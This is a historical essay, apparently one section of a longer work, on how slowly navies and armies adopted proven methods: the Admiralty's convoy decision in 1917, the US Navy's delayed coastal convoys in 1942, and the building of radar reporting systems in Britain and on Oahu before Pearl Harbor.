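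The first convoys needed fewer warships than the argument implies. Eight destroyers from Devonport met each of the first three convoys from Hampton Roads, Virginia, which had 9 to 12 merchant ships each. The convoys arrived nine to twelve days apart, so the same flotilla could serve them all. In June, Atlantic convoys occupied an average of 8 of the 43 destroyers based at Devonport. Only British ships met the first four Hampton Roads convoys, because the American destroyers were mostly escorting troopships and transports. The Americans did take over work that British ships would otherwise have had to do. But the 22 destroyers that Jellicoe counted in February would have been enough for a trial of this size, though this would have left somewhat fewer destroyers for the troopships and patrols they were serving.

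The Grand Fleet had more destroyers. On an average day in April, 50 of its 99 lay in harbor ready to sail, 21 were under repair, and 28 were doing other work. Jellicoe expected the German fleet to come out with at least 88 destroyers, and after allowing for repairs and detachments he could count on only about 70 of his own. The danger was real, because the loss of the battle fleet would have been harder to repair than the loss of any convoy. He still lent 8 to 12 of these destroyers to the Atlantic trade for some months of 1917. No fleet battle took place while they were away, though he could not have known in February that none would.

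### From Hankey's memorandum to Duff's minute

Losses rose every month while the Admiralty considered the question. Jellicoe gives these totals for ships that submarines sank, in gross tons:

| Month (1917) | All ships | British | Allied and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 282,000 | 104,000 | 178,000 |
| February | 464,000 | 256,000 | 208,000 |
| March | 506,000 | 283,000 | 223,000 |
| April | 831,000 | 513,000 | 318,000 |

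Other totals are higher because Jellicoe leaves out fishing boats and all ships sunk by mines or surface raiders. The figures Sims sent to Washington are 72,000 tons higher for February and 65,000 higher for March, and the usual total for April, about 860,000 tons, is some 29,000 higher. Some writers count only ships above a certain size or only British ones. April was far worse than March on any of these counts.

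Hankey wrote his memorandum on 11 February, ten days after unrestricted warfare resumed. He proposed using nearly all the anti-submarine craft on the trade routes as convoy escorts, starting with a small experiment if necessary. Two days later Lloyd George, who had become prime minister in December, showed the paper to Jellicoe, Duff and Sir Edward Carson, the minister in charge of the navy. The admirals accepted its principles but did not see where the escorts would come from. Lloyd George did not ask for a considered reply, and he was soon absorbed in General Nivelle's coming offensive in France. When ministers asked about convoys in March, Jellicoe told them he was considering the matter.

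By the end of March the Admiralty had more than six weeks of results from the coal trade. On 3 April a conference of officers at Longhope in Orkney unanimously recommended convoys for the Scandinavian trade. The United States declared war three days later. When the Longhope report reached London on 11 April, Duff accepted convoys for that route only, because the summer nights there were short and the ships had similar speeds. Jellicoe ordered a trial, with fortnightly reports.

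Sims, an old friend of Jellicoe's, visited him on 10 April, the day after reaching England. Newbolt writes that Sims fully accepted the Admiralty's view that convoy was impossible, which fits Sims's cable of 14 April. But when Lloyd George raised convoys in the War Cabinet on 23 April, he cited the views of Sims and of Sir David Beatty, the new commander of the Grand Fleet, evidently in support. Either Sims had changed his mind in the nine days since his cable, or he was telling the prime minister something he had not told Washington.

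At the same meeting, Jellicoe described the shortage of destroyers as one of the chief obstacles. He later wrote that he had "very nearly" put convoy forward that day because the matter was close to a settlement, but his proposals at the time did not include it. On 25 April, the War Cabinet decided that Lloyd George should visit the Admiralty and investigate all its anti-submarine methods.

Duff sent his minute to Jellicoe the next day. He gave four reasons for a general system of convoys: the sudden rise in losses, the unexpected safety of the French coal trade, the American entry into the war, and the growing need to protect the food supply. He attached estimates of the traffic and of the cruisers and destroyers needed to escort it, and asked for a captain to work out the details. Jellicoe approved on 27 April.

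That same day Jellicoe signed a long warning to Carson that the country was heading for starvation. He wanted the government to withdraw its army from Salonica in Greece, stop importing foreign labor and ban every import the country could live without. He had just agreed to try convoys, which might solve the problem, but he was not yet counting on them. He mentioned them only in passing and gave no hint of his decision.

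When Lloyd George arrived on 30 April, Duff explained why he had changed his mind. The losses in his last report had not seemed bad enough to justify an experiment that might end in disaster. Now they were so heavy that the navy could lose three ships out of every convoy and be no worse off. Three ships would be 15 percent of a convoy of twenty. The Atlantic convoys eventually lost less than 1 percent.

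### Who deserves the credit

Lloyd George later claimed that he had forced convoys on a reluctant Admiralty, which Jellicoe and Carson denied. The dates fit Lloyd George's version, since Duff wrote his minute one day after the War Cabinet arranged the visit. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare adds that dissident officers had been giving the prime minister facts, and that Carson and Jellicoe saw the visit as a threat.

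The strongest evidence against the story that Lloyd George forced the Admiralty to adopt convoys is his own minute of his visit, which Newbolt prints. He wrote that he "was gratified to learn" that Duff had completely altered his view, and he listed Duff's reasons. Fear of the cabinet was naturally not one of them, but Lloyd George did not claim to have given an order either. Duff's paper is unlikely to have been one day's work, since it drew on Henderson's long investigation, the coal-trade results and consultations with the Ministry of Shipping. The Admiralty had also approved the Scandinavian trial two weeks before the War Cabinet planned any visit.

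The announcement of the prime minister's inspection may still have hastened the last step. Duff wrote that the time had come to be ready to introduce convoys "at any moment", which suggests he was finishing a plan. The inspection would have given him a good reason to finish it quickly, and no document that Newbolt prints can rule that out. If so, it brought the decision forward by days or perhaps a few weeks.

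Lloyd George deserves more credit for raising the question in November, when nobody in the navy's own conference did, and for hearing Hankey's argument in February. But if his pressure was decisive, he also shares the blame for the ten weeks after 13 February, when he had the right argument and did not press it. Newbolt, the official historian, treats the affair as proof that cabinet government works well in war, which is generous to both sides.

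Sims had little to do with the decision itself and contributed mainly after it was made. In a telegram of 1 May, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Admiralty told its representatives in Washington that it had adopted convoy in principle and asked whether the United States would provide about 14 ocean escorts for New York. Sims urged his government to agree, warning that the plan would strain British resources to the limit and that America must take on at least one route. His earlier plea for destroyers had already worked, and eighteen reached Queenstown in May.

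### From trial convoys to a full system

The Gibraltar trial convoy of 16 ships reached England after the middle of May. A convoy of 12 left Hampton Roads on the 24th and met its destroyers on 6 June, forty days after Jellicoe's approval. *Appendix A Convoy System* gives the growth of the Atlantic system month by month:

| Month (1917) | Homeward convoys | Ships homeward | Outward convoys | Ships outward |
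|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2 | 28 | – | – |
| June | 4 | 60 | – | – |
| July | 15 | 266 | – | – |
| August | 29 | 447 | 18 | 219 |
| September | 33 | 505 | 37 | 570 |
| October | 37 | 550 | 35 | 490 |
| November | 36 | 517 | 37 | 431 |

Jellicoe recalls that the navy at first convoyed about 40 percent of the homeward trade, then 60, 80 and finally 100 percent. The table roughly supports his account, but if 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, convoys covered only about a tenth of them in June. They covered 40 to 50 percent in July, about three-quarters or a little more in August, and most of the trade in September. Outward ships had no Atlantic convoys until August, although a ship sunk on its way out could not bring back another cargo. The navy did not convoy ordinary coastal shipping until 1918.

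The navy also learned to use its escorts more efficiently. In July it used 48 vessels to bring in nine convoys, and in November it used 116 to escort seventy, about three times as many per vessel. Part of the improvement came from running a regular timetable, which let the same flotillas serve both outward and homeward convoys.

The five stages of adoption can now be dated, though some dates require a judgement:

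| Stage | Date | Weeks since 31 January 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | 31 January 1917 (Holland trade) | 0 |
| Leaders accept it | 26–27 April 1917 | 12 |
| Leaders order convoys | 27 April in principle; late May for regular service | 12 to 16 |
| General use | End of September 1917 | 35 |
| Competent use | November 1917 | up to 43 |

Counting from the coal-trade record of 31 March instead makes each later figure eight weeks shorter. Either way, the delay between the decision and general use, about 22 weeks, was longer than the delay between the evidence and the decision. The Admiralty could have shortened both. Much of the work between April and September was finding officers, fitting ships and arranging ports, which the Admiralty could have begun as a precaution while it was still arguing about escorts.

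### What the delay cost

No one can know how many ships an earlier decision would have saved, but historians can put rough limits on the number. If the rollout had started earlier and proceeded at the same pace, the number of ships saved would be the number of days gained, multiplied by the daily losses without convoys and by the share of those losses that a full system would prevent.

| Assumption | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
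|---|---|---|
| Date of the earlier decision | 31 March 1917 | 31 January 1917 |
| Days gained | 27 | 86 |
| Losses without convoys, tons a day | 16,300 (the March rate) | 27,700 (the April rate) |
| Share prevented | 30% | 60% |
| Tonnage saved | about 130,000 | about 1.4 million |

The 60 percent figure is based on the actual fall in worldwide sinkings of ships over 500 tons, from 226 in April to 87 in September, though convoys were not the only cause. The 30 percent figure allows for submarines turning to ships outside convoys, and for the Mediterranean and coastal trades that the Atlantic system did not cover.

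For comparison, Jellicoe hoped that leaving Salonica would free about 150 ships totaling 400,000 tons, and he thought this worth abandoning a military campaign. The delay over convoys led to the loss of between a third of that tonnage and three and a half times as much. The true figure is probably nearer the middle of that range than the top, because April was an exceptional month, a system started in February would have grown more slowly without American help, and slower deliveries would have offset some of the gain. However, the upper estimate leaves out the possibility of a trial in 1916, when losses were already rising and the Holland convoys had begun.

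### Jellicoe's defense and dismissal

In his 1920 book, Jellicoe insists that the Admiralty itself began convoys, and that it started and extended them as fast as it could find escorts. The documents support his claim that the Admiralty made the decision. He is also right that the number of escorts limited the system in its later stages, but he is much less convincing about the start, because the navy had enough destroyers for a trial well before May. He mocks the many people who claimed to have suggested convoys first, most of whom, he writes, knew nothing of the sea or of how many escorts were available. Hankey's plan was better than the Admiralty's even though he didn't know how many escorts were available either.

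The government dismissed Jellicoe in December 1917, when the convoy system he had approved was already working. Davison attributes the dismissal to a wider loss of confidence. The battle of Jutland in 1916 had disappointed the public, and in the spring of 1917 the Admiralty seemed paralyzed. Newspapers attacked it, and Jellicoe, who disliked dealing with the press, took legal advice on suing the *Daily Mail* for libel. Officers around Herbert Richmond, an outspoken naval reformer, went to journalists and politicians behind their superiors' backs, with Beatty's tacit support.

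The War Cabinet had by then stopped leaving the navy to the admirals. It put Sir Eric Geddes, a railway manager, on the Board of Admiralty with the rank of vice-admiral, and later in 1917 made him First Lord in place of Carson. Geddes reorganized the Admiralty against the advice of its professional members. Davison, citing Arthur Marder's five-volume history of the navy in these years, concludes that the senior officers had lost the political battle in Whitehall. They had always argued that only men who had spent their lives at sea were qualified to run a naval war. After the spring of 1917 it was hard to persuade the prime minister of this, because his civilian secretary had been right about convoys in February.

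## Lessons that did not transfer: the United States coast in 1942

Britain had initially refused to adopt convoys in 1917, but it began them at once when war came again in 1939. By the end of 1941, its main North Atlantic convoys had anti-submarine escorts all the way across. American destroyers had helped escort some of them before the United States entered the war. Yet for the first four months of 1942, the US Navy let most ships off the American coast sail alone.

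Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941 and decided the next day to send submarines to the American coast. They sank their first ship there on 12 January. According to *The Campaign in American Waters*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official history of the British navy in the war, no more than about a dozen submarines operated off the coast at any one time in the early months. They lay submerged by day and came inshore at night to attack on the surface. Lieutenant Commander Hardegen of U-123 spent the night of 18 January off Cape Hatteras in North Carolina, where he saw about twenty steamers, some with their lights on. He sank three and wrote in his diary that ten or twenty submarines could all have found targets.

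An American naval analysis, *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, gives the losses to submarines in all oceans. About 90 percent of the tonnage lost in February was sunk in the western Atlantic area under American command. The table's last column covers the Eastern Sea Frontier, the naval command responsible for the coast from Maine to northern Florida.

| Month (1942) | Ships sunk, all oceans | Gross tons, all oceans | Gross tons, Eastern Sea Frontier |
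|---|---|---|---|
| January | 61 | 324,000 | about 100,000 |
| February | 82 | 470,000 | over 100,000 |
| March | 94 | 532,000 | 159,000 |
| April | 75 | 438,000 | – |
| May | 124 | 604,000 | 23,000 |
| June | 141 | 707,000 | – |
| July | 94 | 472,000 | – |
| August | 108 | 544,000 | none in coastal waters |
| September | 99 | 496,000 | – |

Subtracting the other months from the nine-month total gives the April figures. Roskill's own count for April is 74 ships and 432,000 tons, and he also supplies the Frontier's figure for March. In March, tankers made up 57 percent of the tonnage sunk off the American east coast, in the Gulf of Mexico and in the Caribbean.

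### What the navy already knew

Ignorance does not explain the delay. A strong American naval mission under Admiral Ghormley had been in London since August 1940, and the Admiralty's policy was to give it practically everything Britain had learned. Roskill was one of the officers who carried out this policy, so he had a personal interest in saying that Britain held back nothing important. But Ghormley told Washington at the time that the information was priceless, and the American navy issued British doctrine to its ships well before it entered the war.

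*The Convoy System Considered* (1942), the February chapter of the Eastern Sea Frontier's war diary, described convoy as the classic defense against submarines and said that recent British experience had confirmed this. But it suggested that the coast might be different, because coastal ships could shelter in harbor at night, unlike ships in mid-ocean, and shore-based aircraft could protect them. Admiral Adolphus Andrews, who commanded the Frontier, later added that a coastal convoy had little room to steer around submarines.

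These differences were real, but Britain also ran convoys around its own coast. Andrews's point about steering applied to ships sailing alone as well, and those ships gave a submarine waiting beside a narrow shipping lane many more chances to attack than a convoy did.

### Why convoys waited

On 12 February Admiral Ernest King, commander in chief of the United States Fleet, told Andrews to submit a plan for coastal convoys. Andrews consulted the officers in charge of the coastal naval districts, who all opposed starting immediately, mostly because they had too few ships. Andrews reported that 120 to 130 merchant ships needed protection every day. He had 28 vessels that might serve as escorts, only nine of which could reliably make 14 knots, and his proposed schedule required at least 64. He advised King to wait, and on 6 March King postponed convoys until suitable forces were available.

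Admiral Noble, who ran the British Atlantic escorts from Liverpool, complained on 8 March that his ships were bringing convoys safely across the ocean, but submarines were then sinking many of the merchant ships off America. On 19 March Sir Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord, told King that convoy was urgent and that weak escorts were better than none. King held that "inadequately escorted convoys were worse than none".

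Other American officers shared King's view. A conference he had called to plan the convoys reported on 27 March that an escort must be strong enough to send ships after one submarine without exposing the convoy to others. It set a minimum of five escort ships for 40 to 50 merchant ships. All five had to make 18 knots, and two had to be destroyers. The speed requirement made sense because submarines now attacked at night on the surface, where they could outrun a trawler.

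But King compared weak convoys with strong ones, when the alternative at the time was ships sailing alone with hardly any escort. By the wartime estimates described earlier, putting thirty ships in a convoy cuts a submarine's contacts to about a tenth and doubles the number of ships each salvo sinks. Even if the escorts achieved nothing, a submarine would have to make five successful attacks on every convoy it found for convoys to be as dangerous as sailing alone. One determined captain might manage that against an undefended convoy, but captains seem unlikely to have done so regularly against even a few armed ships.

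Destroyers were scarce because other duties came first. In the accepted account, as HistoryNet summarizes it, transatlantic convoys took most of the Atlantic Fleet's destroyers, and others guarded battleships and aircraft carriers or served in the Caribbean and the South Atlantic. The Pacific war also drew off escorts. The Eastern Sea Frontier's *The Destroyers* (1942) tests this account against the command's own records. In March the Atlantic Fleet had 73 destroyers. On an average day about 60 were fit for duty, and Andrews had about two of them. Fourteen different destroyers served under him that month for a total of 63 days, often while waiting for another assignment. The *Dahlgren* was due to stay a week but left after about three days. When Andrews asked for at least four more destroyers on 30 March, King replied that Andrews was giving too little credit to other demands as imperative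 as his own.

| Area, March 1942 | Share of the world's sinkings | Share of available Atlantic destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Sea Frontier, to 500 miles offshore | 49% | 5% |
| Northern route to Britain | 6% | 42% |
| Caribbean and south to Brazil | 28% | 29% |

The diary labels the sinkings as tonnage, but the percentages match its counts of ships. They do not prove that King should have stripped the northern route of destroyers. Only one of the 519 ships that crossed to Britain in March was lost, probably in part because of the destroyers there. It is harder to explain why Andrews could not use the roughly a quarter of the available strength, about fifteen ships, that was in the Frontier's own waters on ordinary duties with the fleet.

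He sent most of the ships he did have on patrol. Attacks on submarines in the American area rose from about 15 in January to about 60 in April, but the navy had no confirmed success off its own coast until the destroyer *Roper* sank U-85 in mid-April. In March the Admiralty had prepared a review of thirty months of war for Admiral Stark, the new commander of American naval forces in Europe, and it listed the comparative failure of hunting forces first. The commander of the Atlantic Fleet also preferred coastal convoys to hunting patrols. *The Convoy System Considered* (1942), the Frontier's chapter for March, records that he recommended partial convoys for especially valuable cargoes on 7 March.

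Dimming shore lights required no escort ships, so the shortage of escorts cannot excuse this part of the delay. The lights silhouetted ships, and the glare was visible 30 miles out to sea. The army did not order a general dimming along the coasts of New York, New Jersey and Delaware until 28 April, fifteen weeks after the first sinking, according to a newspaper report, *Protection of Shipping*. The order covered a belt 15 miles wide and included every light above the fifteenth storey in New York City. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, said that voluntary control had failed, according to the Press Association's *Dimming of Lights*. He cited a witness who said that the glare had helped a submarine sink a ship.

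### From daylight runs to coastal convoys

From late March, Andrews asked ships to pass Cape Hatteras by day and spend the night in guarded anchorages, and small craft escorted some of them. In April he reported that "escorting of vessels must be adopted" and proposed regular convoys between Cape Lookout and Chesapeake Bay, which would need about twenty small escorts. The local district had 42 on paper, but its commandant answered that he lacked the ships and the men, and that the plan was practically in effect already.

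King had approved the conference's plan on 2 April and set 15 May as the approximate starting date. Andrews nearly delayed it by asking King on 3 May to wait until at least 1 June, in a letter among the papers in Eastern Sea Frontier's *Submarine Activities on the Atlantic Coast* (1942). He argued that his present methods were working, since submarines had sunk only two tankers in the coastal lanes in three weeks. But the same letter described those methods as a weak convoy system, so their success was evidence against waiting for stronger escorts. It was not strong evidence, because the navy had also suspended some sailings in April, and according to the American analysis this did more to reduce losses than better defenses did.

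The first convoy left Hampton Roads for Key West on 14 May, and one sailed the other way the next day. Britain had helped make this possible by lending 24 trawlers and transferring ten corvettes, small ocean-going escorts. It also agreed to run its Halifax convoys every seven days instead of six, which released two escort groups but reduced imports by about 30,000 tons a month.

The submarines responded by looking for ships that still sailed alone. In May, about four submarines sank 41 ships in the Gulf of Mexico, where only about 75 merchant ships were at sea on an average day.

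| Area | Before regular convoys | Regular convoys begin | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East coast | 159,000 tons lost in March | 14 May | 23,000 tons in May; no attacks in coastal waters in August |
| Gulf of Mexico | 220,000 tons in May | July | Submarine numbers fall rapidly after July |
| Caribbean | about 170,000 tons in May | Some tanker routes in May; main routes in July | Over 200,000 tons in August; 130,000 in September |

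Convoys ran for only half of May, so the daylight escorts and longer days must also have contributed to that month's fall in losses on the east coast. Losses fell more slowly in the Caribbean. In August, submarines sank 14 ships from convoys around the Windward Passage and 23 ships east of Trinidad, 20 of which were sailing alone. From the end of August, the navy made New York the hub of an interlocking convoy system, scheduling coastal convoys to arrive a day before the transatlantic convoys they fed departed.

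Wider use of convoys lowered the overall loss rate in the American area during 1942, even though the risk rose for both independents and ships in convoy. Early in the year, the monthly loss rate was 20 percent for independents and 4 percent for ships in convoy. From July to September, when about 50 submarines were at sea there instead of 30, those rates rose to 33 and 6 percent. But the share of shipping in convoy had doubled from 40 to 80 percent, so the average monthly loss rate for all ships fell from 13.6 to 11.4 percent. With 600 ships at sea, that is about 68 losses a month. If only 40 percent had still been in convoy, the same rates would have meant about 133. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, since the submarines' attacks would have been spread over more independents, and each one might have been somewhat safer.

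Convoys on the coast itself lost a smaller share of their ships than those across the wider coastal system, which included the Caribbean. According to the newspaper report *Only Five Sunk from 2000 Escorted Ships*, the American navy announced in August that it had lost only five of the 2,000 ships escorted on the coast since 14 May. The wider system lost about 12 of 1,800 convoyed ships each month.

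### The Marshall-King exchange

General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote to King on 19 June that losses off the Atlantic seaboard and in the Caribbean "now threaten our entire war effort" (Sea History, 1993). He feared that the shortage of ships would keep the army from using its strength against Germany. King replied two days later that escort was the only method that showed any promise, and that patrols and hunts had repeatedly proved futile.

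This was consistent with King's earlier position, because he had objected to weak escorts, never to convoys themselves. But in its March review for Stark, the Admiralty had already reached much the same conclusion about hunting, and King's requirement that escorts be strong had kept ships on patrol in the meantime. Marshall was writing five weeks after convoys began on the east coast, when the worst losses had moved south.

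By then the argument was about how to get more escorts. At the White House on 23 June, King said that one ship saved was worth two ships sunk and that the escort-building program was therefore very important. The State Department's *Douglas Minutes* record two objections. Admiral Land, who was responsible for merchant shipbuilding, said the program would mean building 100 to 150 fewer cargo ships. Lewis Douglas of the War Shipping Administration pointed out that the new escorts would not arrive until early 1943, while the worst shipping shortage would come in the next six to eight months.

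### Too few escorts, or too little organization

Eliot Cohen and John Gooch argue in *Military Misfortunes* (1990) that the American navy failed to learn how to organize anti-submarine warfare. It had studied British equipment and tactics but had not copied the system by which Britain combined intelligence, control of shipping, escorts and aircraft. In their view, the shortage of escorts is not enough to explain the shipping losses.

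Andrews was responsible for the coast but borrowed his destroyers from a fleet that could recall them at any time. On 8 April he told King that the Frontier's organization "does not meet present war conditions", according to the Eastern Sea Frontier's *The Reorganization of the Frontier* (1942). Convoys also needed harbor offices, commodores, signalmen and coal for the trawlers at Key West. Andrews's staff allowed fifteen days for these preparations, but the conference that planned them did not meet until five weeks after King first asked for a plan. It was July before a single section at King's headquarters controlled convoys and routing throughout the American area.

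The number of escorts provides a test of both explanations:

| Date | Escorts available on the east coast | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 28 usable vessels, mostly slow | At least 64 for all coastal convoys |
| 27 March | 3 destroyers and 8 submarine chasers, besides trawlers and small cutters | 31 destroyers and 47 smaller escorts for the east coast and Caribbean |
| 14 May | 9 destroyers, 5 corvettes, 9 submarine chasers, 2 gunboats and 10 trawlers, in five groups | 25 escorts of 18 knots, including 10 destroyers, for the Key West route |

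In February and March the navy really was short of escorts, and no reorganization could have supplied 78 of them. But the convoys that began in May did not meet the navy's minimum standard either. Andrews complained that each would have only three or four escorts capable of 18 knots. The convoys still worked, which is good evidence that King and the conference had set the standard too high.

The navy could probably have started a smaller convoy system about six weeks earlier. Nine of the fifteen destroyers on fleet duties off the coast, plus the fourteen British trawlers ready by the end of March, would have given each of five groups four or five escorts. The fleet would have had to give up some protection or training, and the escorts would have been weaker than those of May. Starting only on the east coast would also have sent the submarines south sooner, so the convoys would have prevented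 fewer losses overall than the coast suffered in those six weeks. Production limited how fast the navy could extend convoys, but King's standard for escorts and his allocation of destroyers delayed the first ones.

Sea History faults King's priorities more than his organization, arguing that Marshall understood the importance of the Atlantic supply line better than King did. The distribution of destroyers fits that criticism, although King also had to fight a Pacific war that the United States was losing until June.

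Because the evidence for convoys was much older than the American campaign, the fairest starting point for measuring the delay is the first sinking:

| Stage | Date | Weeks since 12 January 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | Before the United States entered the war | – |
| Leaders accept it | 12 February, if King's request for a plan counts as acceptance | 4 |
| Leaders order convoys | 2 April; first sailing on 14 May | 11; first sailing 17 |
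| General use | July | 24 to 29 |
| Competent use | September, when the Caribbean began to improve | up to 37 |

The acceptance date makes King look quicker to adopt convoys than he was, because he attached a condition that his forces could not meet. Convoys came into general use 13 to 17 weeks after the order, compared with about 22 weeks in Britain in 1917. The Americans could borrow British escorts and had a working system to follow, which they copied fairly quickly once they had decided to use convoys.

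## Radar needed procedures as well as sets: Britain, Pearl Harbor and the Solomons

In 1942 the American navy could copy a convoy system that Britain had already tested. The US Army had a similar opportunity with radar, because by the summer of 1940 Britain had a working air defense that relied on it. The army on Oahu obtained radar sets but created little of the organization that made them useful in Britain. The navy had radar in many of its ships by the autumn of 1942 but needed another year of fighting to learn how to use it at night.

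### Rehearsals before the radar was ready

In early 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, a government scientist, proposed locating aircraft by the echoes of radio pulses. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding was impressed, and officials proposed a £10,000 grant on condition that a demonstration succeeded, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. In February a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver on the ground picked up radio waves reflected by the aircraft. The trial proved that detection was possible, but it did not measure the bomber's distance and could not show whether fighters could use the information.

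Staff work on how to use the information began within months. The endnotes to *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) list a note of 24 September 1935 on how to plot reports from radar stations, and a conference on organization a month later. Britain could also build on an older system. In 1918 Major-General E. B. Ashmore had organized the defense of London with gridded maps, standard counters and a fixed sequence for reports. He later founded the Observer Corps, whose members tracked aircraft over land. In a talk printed in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), the historian Derek Wood called Ashmore the first pioneer of air defense, and an often forgotten one. Accounts in which Dowding and a few scientists rescued an air force that cared only about bombing tend to leave out this earlier system.

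The first radar station, at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast, was working by August 1936, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*. That same year, the first attempt to show that radar could guide fighters to an enemy was "almost disastrous", according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015).

Meanwhile Henry Tizard, a chemist who chaired the government's committee on the science of air defense, had persuaded the air force to practice interceptions without radar. Officials discussed his proposal in July 1936, and progress reports on the exercises date from September 1936 to January 1937. At Biggin Hill, a fighter airfield south of London, controllers received reports of bombers' positions like those radar stations would later supply, and used them to direct fighters toward the bombers by radio.

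The controllers settled on a simple geometric method, which pilots called the Tizzy angle after Tizard. Suppose a bomber is 40 miles from a fighter and flying at 50 degrees to the straight line between them. If the fighter also flies at 50 degrees to that line, on the same side, the line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides. Each aircraft then flies 40 ÷ (2 × cos 50°) miles, or about 31, to the point where the courses cross. At 180 miles an hour, both would get there in a little over ten minutes. A faster fighter would arrive first and could wait. A controller could judge the angle by eye on a map, and judge it again whenever the bombers turned.

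The Biggin Hill trials showed that fighters could find bombers once someone knew where they were, while engineers were still working on using radar to locate them. A trial of the whole system would have mixed up these two problems. Because they were tested separately, the air force still had evidence that better stations would be worth having when the radar demonstration went badly. Penley writes that the results convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day. Three days after the last progress report, the air force had a paper on the signals equipment it would need to use the method in operations.

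Real stations produced messier information than the exercises did. Two stations might report the same raid in slightly different places, and Wood compares the early plots to a spider's web. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey to work on reporting, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. The staff soon discarded one unreliable device for passing on readings from the radar screen and used the telephone instead. The group and the air force developed the filter room, where staff compared reports from several stations and worked out a single track for each raid before passing it on.

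### How a report reached a pilot

By 1940 the Chain Home coastal radar stations could detect a German raid while it was still forming up over France. An operator telephoned its range, position and height to the filter room at Bentley Priory, Dowding's headquarters outside London. Plotters there marked the reports on a map with colored counters, as Bentley Priory Museum's *RAF Bentley Priory Headquarters Fighter Command Filter Room* describes. They canceled false tracks, merged duplicates and gave the raid a number, which it kept while it was over Britain.

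The cleaned-up track went simultaneously to the operations room next door and to the fighter groups, which each defended a region. The groups passed it to their sectors, each of which controlled several airfields. Chain Home faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps took over tracking once the raid crossed the coast. Group headquarters chose which sectors should respond. The sector controller ordered his squadrons up and directed them by radio until their leader saw the enemy, then handed over command to him.

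The following timetable for a daylight raid shows how little time the defenders had to spare. It is based on round, assumed figures, with bombers flying at 180 miles an hour and first detected 90 miles from where the fighters should meet them.

| Minutes after detection | Event | Distance left to the meeting place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coastal station detects the raid | 90 miles |
| 4 | Filtered track reaches group and sector | 78 miles |
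| 9 | Group judges the raid's direction and orders a squadron up | 63 miles |
| 12 | Squadron is airborne | 54 miles |
| 27 | Squadron reaches 18,000 feet | 9 miles |
| 30 | Raid arrives | 0 |

A five-minute delay anywhere in this chain would leave the fighters still climbing when the bombers passed overhead. If the first warning came from observers on a coast 30 miles away, the whole response would have to fit into ten minutes, which is less than the climb alone takes. Radar added 20 minutes of warning, but slow filtering or an undecided controller could easily have used them up.

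Dowding controlled nearly everything the system depended on, including the fighters, the Observer Corps, the barrage balloons and, from 1939, the anti-aircraft guns. Everyone used the same map grid and plotting procedures. According to Wood, staff had practiced until the procedures were automatic, and by July 1940 they had removed most of the faults. They had also prepared for damage. When German bombers badly hit the radar station at Poling, a mobile set was working in nearby woods within about a day and a half. German listeners across the Channel heard transmissions resume and concluded that the chain was still intact.

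The defenses still had serious gaps in 1940. Better radios arrived slowly, so most fighters used older high-frequency sets. British fighter pilots had no dinghies and no organized rescue service in the Channel, and Wood blames the Air Ministry for the resulting deaths. Dowding had given his group commanders wide freedom without settling how they should reinforce one another. Exercises in August 1939 had exposed this weakness, and in 1940 it led to a bitter quarrel between groups. The system also worked much less well at night, when a pilot guided to within a few miles of a bomber usually could not see it and needed radar in his own aircraft to find it.

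People died because of these faults, but the system still generally put squadrons in the path of daylight raids. WW2 Today's *'Enemy Sighted'* quotes Dowding's later statement that no other means could have given the warnings the system supplied. He was judging his own work, but neither the Observer Corps nor the army's sound locators could detect a raid while it was still over France.

### Oahu, 7 December 1941

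The US Army demonstrated a crude radar to the secretary of war on 26 May 1937, according to Thompson's *Radar demonstration transforms the Army* (2025). The Army created an Aircraft Warning Service in December 1939, and on Thanksgiving Day 1941 it moved a mobile set to Opana in northern Oahu (National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*). Operators at Opana and the other sets telephoned their reports to an information center at Fort Shafter, near Honolulu. On paper, this center resembled the British model, with liaison officers from several services who would identify each track as friendly or unknown. In practice, the center bore little resemblance to that model, according to Radomes' *December 7, 1941*, an account on a radar history website.

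On 7 December the radar sets were due to operate from 4 to 7 in the morning. At Opana, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott kept theirs on a little longer for practice, and at 7:02 they detected a large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. By then the plotters at the information center had gone to breakfast, and the only officer left was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. Lockard told him that the flight was the largest he had ever seen on the equipment, according to Monmouth Timeline, a local history website. At about 7:20 Tyler replied, "Well, don't worry about it." The first bombs fell at around 7:55.

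Tyler told the first official inquiry that he had seen the plotting board in operation only once before that morning (Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). When a general asked whether he was acting as the controller, who would direct fighters, or as the controller's assistant, he answered that he did not know what his duties were. Colonel Kenneth Bergquist, who had put him on the roster, later said that Tyler was there mainly to learn. Bergquist told another inquiry it was "in the back of my mind" that officers in trouble should call him, but he could not recall telling them so (Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*).

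Bergquist was the operations officer of the island's fighter command and had been trying for months to build a proper center. Only three men on Oahu had enough training to act as controllers, and one was Bergquist, who was in bed when the attack began. The three-hour schedule came from army headquarters in Hawaii. Bergquist had added an officer on his own initiative because he saw no point in running the stations if nobody acted on their reports.

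On 24 November he met representatives of the navy and the army's signal office and asked for 24-hour operation as soon as possible. The gasoline generators kept breaking down, but he later told the Roberts Commission that there had still been enough men and equipment to run around the clock. When the Army Board asked whether the meeting had produced results, he replied, "After the 7th, sir." The center then ran three shifts, a schedule that had supposedly been impossible, though trained operators were so scarce that some strained their eyes on long watches. The army borrowed a radar from the Marine Corps, and a naval officer took another from the damaged battleship *California* and installed it in the hills behind Fort Shafter, according to Radomes.

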